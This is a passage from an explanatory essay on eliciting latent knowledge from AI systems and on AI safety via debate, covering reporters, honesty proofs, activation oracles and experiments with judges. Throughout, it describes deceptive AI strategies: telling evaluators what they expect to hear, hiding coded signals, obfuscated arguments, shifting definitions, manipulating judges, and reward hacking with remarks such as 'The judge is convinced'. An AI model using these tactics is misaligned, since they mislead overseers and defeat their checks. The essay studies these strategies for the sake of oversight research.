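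A reporter can earn this reward by choosing its answers at random, with the predictor's state as the random seed. Suppose a person watching the footage would put the chance of a hidden theft at 5 percent. The reporter could scramble the numbers in the state and use the result to answer "stolen" in about 5 percent of cases. Its answers would vary with the state and always be consistent with the footage, but they would be unrelated to whether the diamond was gone.

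Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter only if its answers helped a second AI with some task, since random answers would not help much. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI in code, through its choice of words or arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot check. Blocking simple codes makes this kind of signaling harder. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that it could defeat only by assuming subtler codes were available.

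Christiano and colleagues still thought the problem might be solved by penalizing the reporter's computing time and choosing the right training data, because a direct translator can reuse computation that the predictor has already done. Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

### Making the teacher's answers come out true

Suppose developers could guarantee that the reporter works like a dictionary, linking each human word to some part of the predictor and reading its answers from there. The dictionary could still be wrong, because training checks only that it makes the teacher's answers true. Many dictionaries may pass that check, including some in which "diamond" refers to a part of the network that has nothing to do with diamonds.

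Suppose a predictor has a billion on-off units that switch at random, independently of each other. The teacher has labeled 20 scenarios by whether the diamond is in the room. Each unit has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of matching all 20 answers by luck. About 950 units would match, and the reporter could use any of them as its "diamond" unit. With 60 answers, the chance that even one unit matches by luck falls below one in a billion. Real units are not independent and a reporter can combine them, so the numbers would differ, but more answers do eliminate accidental matches.

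They do not eliminate a reporter that invents a reading of the network to fit its answers. Such a reporter first works out what the teacher would say, then looks for a reading that makes this answer true. It may be able to find one, because by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct such interpretations. The reporter's answers would then be true of the network under the invented reading, whatever had happened to the diamond.

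This reporter is a human simulator with an extra step, and nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce it. Still, it shows that developers need the *intended* reading of the network, which the teacher's answers do not determine. They might get closer to that reading by training the reporter on labels from experts who trace how the network computes its outputs. Those labels would depend on the network's structure, but the reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the experts made.

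Researchers also disagree about whether any algorithm could find the intended reading automatically. The argument against this starts with a hypothetical algorithm that never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", and correctly says "yes" in at least one case that people cannot label. Developers could add that case to the training set and run the algorithm again. If they could always find a suitable predictor for the next round, they could keep extending the set, possibly until it covered every case.

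An algorithm with both guarantees seems unlikely to exist, because how people extend a concept often depends on what they want it for. Suppose a machine cuts the diamond into two smaller stones. Someone who wants the material may say the diamond is still in the room, while a museum that wants a famous gem may say it is gone. The training answers were about where an intact diamond was, so they contain no information about this choice.

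Critics reply that repeating the procedure cannot add information that the original labels lacked, so the process would stop. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous" about the two stones and still be useful in the many cases where the diamond is clearly present or clearly gone. Defenders of the argument respond that recognizing which changes make a case ambiguous also requires knowing what people care about. The argument is still not a proof. It seems to be a good reason to doubt that a reporter could extend human concepts indefinitely, but a weak reason to doubt that it could detect an ordinary theft.

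### A proof about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) states the problem mathematically. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect variables that stand for facts, an agent's decisions and its rewards. One diagram describes the real environment, and another describes the agent's beliefs about it.

Suppose someone asks for the value of a variable Y, and the agent has observed o. Writing P_A for the probabilities the agent assigns, the answer y is *honest* if

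P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely, and *truthful* if it is correct. A soccer referee who trusts an assistant's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers could then reward honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always recognize them.

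In practice, training rewards answers that match an evaluator's best guess. The first of two theorems about this concerns an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes, meaning that in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. A robustly capable agent chooses the answer with the highest expected reward in every training situation. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every such agent is dishonest, because where the two guesses differ, it gives the answer it expects from the evaluator even though it believes another.

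Friedl and colleagues use code checking as an example. Suppose an engineer judges 1,000 snippets of code and always approves code with long comments, including 50 snippets that contain bugs. An honest agent that finds every bug matches 950 of the engineer's verdicts. An *evaluation simulator*, a human simulator generalized to include non-human evaluators, matches all 1,000. If the engineer had instead made 50 random slips, no agent could have predicted them, and no strategy would have done better than honesty.

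The second theorem removes the mistakes. The evaluator is now perfect on every training case but wrong in some situation outside training. Suppose the engineer judges all 1,000 training snippets correctly, but another 100 contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the honest agent again finds every bug, the scores are:

| Snippets | Answers compared with | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
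|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training | the engineer's verdicts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 that fool the engineer | the truth | 100 | 0 |
| 100 that fool the engineer | the engineer's verdicts | 0 | 100 |

The agents agree on every training snippet and disagree on all of the other 100. If the engineer tested them on those 100, the evaluation simulator would look perfect and the honest agent would look useless.

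To prove the general result, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals: giving the most likely true answer and matching the evaluator. The same behavior is best for both goals in training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between capable agents may produce an agent with either one. Outside training the goals conflict, and the agent may have the wrong one.

Friedl and colleagues prove that such a strategy cannot *guarantee* an honest agent, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. The theorem does not establish how often the strategy would produce an honest agent, so developers who would accept honesty in 99 percent of training runs cannot use it to tell whether they could get it.

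The proof also assumes that the people and the AI use exactly the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Sharing variables does not guarantee honesty. The engineer and the agent both know what a bug is, but the agent may know that a snippet has one and still report that it does not. Without shared variables, it is also unclear what an honest answer would be when a question refers to something the AI does not represent. Friedl and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

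### Ways around the proof

The theorem covers only strategies that are indifferent between agents that do equally well in training. Developers might avoid its conclusion by using more than the agent's behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on methods that examine a model's internals. The penalties on reporters were attempts of this kind. The theorem does not rule out such penalties, and the counterexamples count only against the particular ones proposed.

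Abram Demski won one of the Alignment Research Center's prizes for a proposal that resembles a counterfactual test inside the predictor. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters the reporter's answer to one question, let the predictor recompute everything that depends on the change, and look at the reporter's other answers. This test uses information about how the predictor works, which no list of answers contains.

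Developers can also tell the model how reliable its evaluator is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* with a small language model that had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Each prompt included a label for the evaluator's suggestibility. The test used a label the model had never seen in training, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

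The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without labels. Labels assigned at random gave no improvement, so the extra text alone does not explain the difference. But the method failed in three of the nine training runs, and the model still tended to agree with users. Harris and colleagues also knew exactly how suggestible each evaluator was, whereas someone checking code does not know when they have been fooled and so cannot know when to attach a label saying they were.

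### Putting questions to internal states

Researchers have also begun to train language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a neural network produces at one layer while processing an input. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) calls these question-answering models *activation oracles*. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, called the target, with additional training.

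To ask a question, a researcher runs the target on some text and saves its activations. The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder for each saved activation. At each placeholder, the software adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own early activation h, scaled so that the two have the same length:

new h = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a movie review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the text that produced the activations, a task that needs no human labels.

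The main tests used target models that researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one, based on the game Taboo, the target gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading the target's internals. In another, the target secretly followed an encoded instruction. The oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method, but prompting the target in the right way worked better than either.

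In a third test, targets had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle received only activations from a sentence giving a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, and one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly. The open models were right more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly, but they did badly when the same questions required a yes or no. Some of the knowledge may therefore have been hard to find in the activations.

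These results show that an oracle can sometimes recover information that the target will not state. But the oracle was wrong about the secret word roughly four times out of five, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it often guesses even when its confidence is low. They could count the errors because they knew the secrets, but nobody would know the correct answers in the SmartVault.

An oracle may also attribute its own inferences to the target. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers worked on the project, gives the example of a target that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target's. In a lending case, an oracle might infer that an applicant was young and wrongly suggest that the model had used age in its decision.

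### Whether the answers go beyond the input

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this concern on two earlier methods for turning activations into words. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. One method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, trains a model to read activations in much the same way as an activation oracle is trained. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a language model without extra training.

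The researchers asked for facts connected with the input, such as the currency of a country it named. For comparison, they gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw the input text but no activations. The scores are the average proportion of correct answers across six sets of questions:

| Method | What it received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
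| Patchscopes | activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no overall advantage, so success on these questions cannot show that a method reveals anything about the target's internals. A reader might recover the input text from the activations and then answer from its own general knowledge.

To see whether that was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary model that saw only the reconstruction scored 0.82 on questions about currencies, compared with 0.79 for Latent Interpretation Tuning. It did worse on questions about which sport an athlete played, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.84. The activations evidently preserved enough of the text to answer many of the questions.

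Li and colleagues then gave the reader and the target different knowledge. The reader's answers often reflected its own knowledge, even when the target lacked it. That would be a serious fault in a reporter, whose purpose is to report the other model's knowledge.

The secret-word results are harder to explain this way, because the word appears nowhere in the input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) considers both studies and concludes that, under its definitions, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only when a model has been trained to keep such a secret. Most of the evidence that oracles convey more than the input therefore comes from models with planted secrets, and the oracles' accuracy on those models is still modest.

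If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in oracles that were trained further, which may fail to report a concept that is present in the activation. Oracles also give vague answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

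*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes using separate models to read an activation and to answer questions about it. The first model turns the activation into text without access to the questions, and the second answers them using only that text. People can inspect the text before relying on the answer, although a missing detail may mean only that the first model failed to recover it. Natural language autoencoders also describe activations without being given a question.

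That matters because an oracle answers only the questions people ask. Anthropic lists this as a limit of the method because auditors may not know what to look for. Even a perfectly honest reporter, asked only about income, debts and employment, could leave the lender unaware that its model was evaluating applicants by how they wrote.

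## The view that a rival AI should contest the terms

Supporters of debate want to give a second AI a reason to raise anything people did not think to ask about, such as writing style in the lender's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*.

### How the game works

Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave more true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debates.

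Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one path through all the possible points and counterpoints, but if both debaters choose their best reply each time, that path is good evidence about the rest. In the same way, an amateur can watch two professionals play a game of Go and get a fair idea of which is better.

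Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say needs testing in each setting. Like a human simulator, a debater is rewarded for convincing a person, so its opponent has to make false claims unconvincing.

Suppose Alice explains the lender's model by saying that it approves people with steady jobs. Bob has studied the same model and knows that writing style also affects its decisions. He asks the judge to take an approved application, add some slang, leave the job unchanged and run the model again. The decision flips, so Alice loses. The judge only had to recognize that writing style mattered once Bob pointed it out, so nobody had to list it in advance or think to ask about it.

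This works only if Bob knows about the effect of writing style. Researchers usually make the debaters two copies of one model, which gives them roughly equal knowledge but also the same blind spots, so both may have missed the effect.

The judge may not need to understand every term. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can still conclude that this one is unique, because the step is purely logical. But Irving and colleagues worry about the many concepts that people use but can't formalize, since a judge can't check those mechanically.

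Their one experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. It had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by an honest debater and a liar. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The liar had to name its false digit at the start, and it did much better when the researchers let it adapt the lie during the game. In a debate in words, a liar can avoid committing to one claim by using an ambiguous term.

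### Setting the framework first

In late 2019, an OpenAI team tried debate with people, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one by any means. Most of the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

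The early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or answered with a new question. Often the dishonest debater broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made individually true statements within that framework. An honest debater who could only attack the framework did worse than one who also presented a positive case.

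The lender's figures would suit this strategy well. Alice could truthfully say that the model approved 450 of the 500 applicants with steady jobs and rejected 450 of the 500 without them. If Bob spends his time checking these figures, he accepts jobs as the subject of the debate.

The team changed the rules so that both debaters present their own arguments at the same time and then attack each other's. Under this rule, Bob would have described the effect of writing style before seeing Alice's figures. Later rules also let a debater challenge the framework by making the next round about whether the statements so far support one answer over the other. Bob could then object even when every individual statement is true. But the judge still has to do the hard part, which is recognizing that the statements do not support the conclusion.

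### The iceberg and its displacement

To stop debaters from wandering, the team made them split each argument into a few short claims. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which they split further, and so on until the judge could settle a single narrow point. But each side had only 250 characters per argument, too few to define unfamiliar terms, so the dishonest debater could wait to see which claim was attacked and then choose a convenient meaning for its terms.

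One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

Suppose the iceberg has 100 liters of ice, weighing 90 kilograms, around a 20-liter air bubble that is fully underwater. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 90 liters. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice settles lower.

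| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and air below the waterline | 90 liters | 90 liters |
| Only the ice below the waterline | 70 liters | 90 liters |

"The displacement increases" is true of the ice alone, but "so the water spills over" follows only if the total displacement increases, which it doesn't. When the honest debater attacked one step, the dishonest debater used the meaning of "displacement" that made that step correct.

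Barnes and colleagues list several more ambiguities in the same phrase. "Displacement" can refer to the volume under the waterline or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the force pressing down, which is slightly smaller because the iceberg also displaces some air, which buoys it up. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but often failed to do so clearly in the available space. Judges cannot simply punish vague language either, because honest debaters also use it.

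### What cross-examination does to the primes argument

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their remedy with an argument about prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10: 2, 3, 5 and 7. A dishonest debater claims that there are five, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The argument counts 5 twice, but "between" is vague enough to hide this. The debater answers a challenge to either count by saying that 5 obviously belongs in that range, and answers the objection that the ranges overlap by saying that they obviously don't.

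*Cross-examination* lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent. The software saves this copy at the moment the opponent makes a statement, so it does not know which part of the argument will come under attack. The questioner can ask what "between" means and show the answer to the judge. Every possible answer damages the argument:

| Ends of the range included | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What goes wrong |
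|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | The counts are right but include 5 twice |
| Upper only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count is wrong |
| Lower only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | The first count is wrong |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are wrong |

In the team's example, the dishonest side includes only the upper end of the range. The honest side then attacks the claim that there are two primes between 5 and 10, and the judge needs to check only that claim.

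Refusing to settle on a definition doesn't help a debater much, because the questioner can put the same question to several copies. If each copy chose between two definitions at random, ten copies would all agree only about 0.2 percent of the time. The honest debater could then show the judge two conflicting answers. A debater that gives no definition at all also looks evasive when quoted.

Cross-examination works the same way in the iceberg example. If the copy answers that "displacement" means only the ice, the honest debater disputes the step from displacement to spilling. If it means ice and air, the honest debater disputes the claim that displacement increases. A debater defending the lender's rejection would also have to choose between two meanings, because that defense used "reliable" to mean first paying on time and then writing carefully.

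Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no accuracy figures. Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to devise substitutes for copying, such as replaying the debate from an earlier point if an answer surprised the opponent. An honest debater might also fail cross-examination if the question is obscure enough, since two honest copies could answer it differently.

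### From PSPACE to NEXP

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that a fast but limited judge can settle any of these problems by watching a debate between perfect players.

Counting the primes up to an enormous number is one such problem. Alice gives the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They divide that half again and continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Each count is short enough to read, so the judge can follow the process.

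Suppose the debate is about a simulation whose state at any moment is a map with a trillion squares. Alice says the simulation goes from map A to map B to map C. A description of B that the judge can read will fit a huge number of maps. If Bob attacks the step from A to B, Alice can take B to be a map that follows from A. If he attacks the step from B to C, she can take B to be a different map that leads to C.

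With cross-examination, Bob does not need a full description of B. He finds a square on which the two versions differ, asks a copy of Alice about it, and attacks whichever step the answer makes false. As the debate continues, the copies' answers commit Alice to every detail of a map that nobody could read in full.

This extends debate to the class NEXP, which contains problems whose solutions may need an astronomically long proof, provided a computer with enough time could check it. In an explanation, an AI could then use a concept whose full definition is too long for the judge to read, and its opponent could still hold it to any particular detail of that definition.

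The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict each other's answers, so Bob always knows which square to ask about. Real debaters will often not know. If a concept takes a million numbers to define and the judge can read 250 characters, several meanings will remain possible after any short exchange. Cross-examination then helps only if Bob can find the detail that exposes the switch.

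### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with a few false steps and neither debater knows which steps are false. They report that this became a serious problem even after their team had dealt with evasion and shifting definitions.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of smaller primes. Quick tests can establish that such factors exist, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims there are none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but an honest debater who could tell which would be on the way to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range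 in two and repeats the argument.

An honest argument can look much the same to a judge as a dishonest one. Suppose the honest debater gives a long proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof contains a mistake somewhere, just as the honest debater said about the claims about factors. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest argument.

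To build such an argument in physics, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim also has to be useful if the judge accepts it. After repeating this many times, the debater either ends up defending something true or has enough false claims to support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

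Judges can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones are often long too. The team wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single claim. If 30 claims each had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, there would be only about a 74 percent chance that all of them were.

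Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. An expert may reach a conclusion quickly using concepts that took years to learn. To convince a layperson, the expert has to restate the reasoning without those concepts, and the restatement may be very long and follow a different path. The expert's knowledge may not help much in finding an error in the restatement. An AI whose internal variables do not match human ones would have the same problem. It could detect that its opponent's explanation was wrong but be unable to find the wrong step in terms the judge understands.

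Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to check. For real systems, this limit undoes most of the gain from PSPACE to NEXP.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only assigns a probability to each. Alice then chooses a claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She earns more when his probability is further off, but only if she gets the direction right.

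Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error is at most about 0.01. She therefore gains very little by making an argument she cannot follow herself.

This has a cost for honest provers. If a correct argument depends on every one of many uncertain claims, Bob can defeat it by giving them all low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that are *stable*, which means that

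chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance that any one of the smaller claims changes from true to false or the reverse. The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 of 60 studies do, reversing ten of them removes the majority. If someone picks those ten at random from the 40, each has a 1 in 4 chance of reversal and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ = 4. If 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one reversal would be enough, so each supporting study would have only a 1 in 50 chance of reversal, and ρ would be 50.

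An honest prover wins if it can find a stable way to split the problem into claims it can answer. An honest estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting obfuscated ones. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 version corrects.

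*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the rules. Bob either objects that the argument is too fragile or picks a claim to debate next. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim each time. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, he catches her in at least one debate out of 64 on average, so he will very likely catch her if the debate is repeated enough times. Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each question instead of only on average. The paper also proves that no other method can do substantially better unless it assumes something about how people judge.

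However, a stable argument can still reach a false conclusion if its vocabulary is misleading. Suppose Alice argues that the lender's model decides by employment because the job rule matches most of its decisions. She splits this into 1,000 claims, one for each applicant, and 900 of them are true. Someone would have to reverse 400 of the 900 to remove the majority, so ρ is 2.25. This makes her argument more stable than the one about the drug, even though its conclusion is false.

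The theorem excludes this argument only by assuming that correct answers to the smaller claims settle the original one. In Li, Xun and colleagues' version, all parties agree at the start on how the answers combine, and people can easily verify that a proposed split is valid. A judge would therefore have to notice that matching decisions do not establish what causes them. If the judge misses this, Bob can check any number of applicants without exposing the problem.

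### What the safety case asks of the judge

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, outline one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. According to the institute's summary, training by debate would reward the right behavior if developers also had a solution to obfuscated arguments, guarantees that training explores enough strategies, and "good human input". Further training during use would then keep the system behaving well enough in low-stakes settings, where a single error does little harm.

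The mathematical work on debate describes more exactly what good input would be. It represents human judgment as an *oracle*, which gives one fixed answer to any question a debater asks. The judge has to answer the small question at the end correctly and, in Li, Xun and colleagues' version, recognize whether a split is valid, but does not need to understand the whole problem. This also assumes that each question has one meaning, but a person who hears "displacement" may answer differently depending on which meaning the last speaker suggested.

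A judge's high average accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a judge would answer 999 of 1,000 possible final questions correctly. A dishonest debater who can steer the debate to the remaining question could still win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that similarly finds that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, although a varied jury might reduce the risk.

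### Experiments on judges

Carro and colleagues also review the earlier experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In that setting, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker models act as judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

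The advantage was less consistent when judges could see the same information as debaters. In that setting, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters for explanations because an opponent that cannot recognize a misleading one has nothing useful to tell the judge.

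Researchers have also used debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with ordinary training, in which one AI scores another's answers. A model that argued alone learned to influence its judge with remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Training with debate reduced such tricks. With a weaker judge, letting the first model reply to its critic raised accuracy nearly to the level the standard judge had reached without the reply. A weaker judge may therefore benefit more from a longer exchange, but the judge was an AI, so this may not apply to people.

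In an October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, 507 participants across five experiments read about scientific topics such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs, then chose between a true and a false statement. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after. Consultancy did not help; accuracy was 51.3 percent before it and 48.8 percent after. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident voters, debate raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

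These are real improvements, but they fall far short of the 90 percent that Barnes and colleagues wanted. AI judges had mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

The study did not test shifting terms, because its rules discouraged them. Each debater had to keep to one coherent line of reasoning, partly to stop it from exploiting ambiguous language. Carro and colleagues worried that the debaters might otherwise drift toward the same position in different words. This requirement made the debates easier to compare, but it also removed the strategy that had caused so much trouble in the physics debates.

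*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested debaters that tried to manipulate the judge. Two AIs argued about a detective story with a known culprit, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account, an argument and a rebuttal. Both had access to the same story, and neither could invent evidence.

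The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments in four ways:

- *Anchoring* moved information so that an early impression would influence later judgments.
- *Verbosity* added length and an extra supporting reason.
- *Fallacy oversight* added faulty reasoning in the hope that judges wouldn't notice it.
- *Pro-jargon* used technical or legal language that added no substance.

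They made two versions of each change for each side. That gave 17 debates per story and 68 in total. After excluding 31 people who failed a comprehension check or read too fast, they had 369 participants, each of whom judged one debate.

The changes moved judgments toward the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. The study is therefore good evidence that the manipulations worked as a group, but it does little to show which worked best.

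The effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because the researchers showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the study does not show how often a model would learn them in training.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 percent when the accuser spoke second. This would fit the physics team's experience that whoever sets the framework gains an advantage. But the speaking order was fixed for each story, and the culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap could come from differences between the stories.

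Noticing the manipulation seemed to help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the others. Among participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges toward such evidence, although people who already reasoned well may have been more likely to mention it.

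Pro-jargon, the manipulation closest to a choice of vocabulary, had an estimated effect of 7.2 points. But it described the same evidence in technical words, whereas the lender's job rule replaced the variable that mattered with another. Anchoring could affect the framework by changing what judges heard early, but the opponent could still discuss the same facts. No debater in the study had to win by changing the meaning of a term partway through.

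The physics debates are still the most direct evidence on framework control and shifting definitions, but the team did not count how often these strategies worked, so the debates show only that they can work. A controlled experiment could give every judge the same facts about a model like the lender's and have the dishonest debater explain it in terms of jobs. Some opponents would be allowed only to dispute the figures, some could introduce writing style, and some could also cross-examine. Comparing the judges' accuracy across these groups would separate the benefit of contesting the terms from the general benefit of hearing a second side.

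## The view that the AI should choose the words

In the debate about the lender, Bob was able to object to the job rule because English already has a phrase for writing style. But a model may rely on variables that have no name in any language. People couldn't put such a variable on a list or ask about it, and a rival AI would struggle to describe it to a judge. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that the explaining AI has to supply the terms, either by learning new words or by describing its internal states as best it can.

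### Concepts that people have no word for

In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts, and the program went on to win. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo had recognized a general pattern that people had never thought of. Nobody has yet identified the pattern.

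The evidence from chess is more direct. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted from AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, concepts that human players lacked, and taught them to four grandmasters. All four had won some kind of world championship, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary players could learn the same concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines share fewer concepts than it seems. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rename it something like sentiment with a small M for "machine", because the familiar word encourages people to assume an exact match. The lender's "financial stability" score had the same problem. Nobody would have mistaken a score with a made-up name for a fact about an applicant's finances, although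 the name would not have revealed that the score tracked formal writing.

They propose creating *neologisms*, new words that people and machines share. A good one needs a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" applies to nearly everything. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

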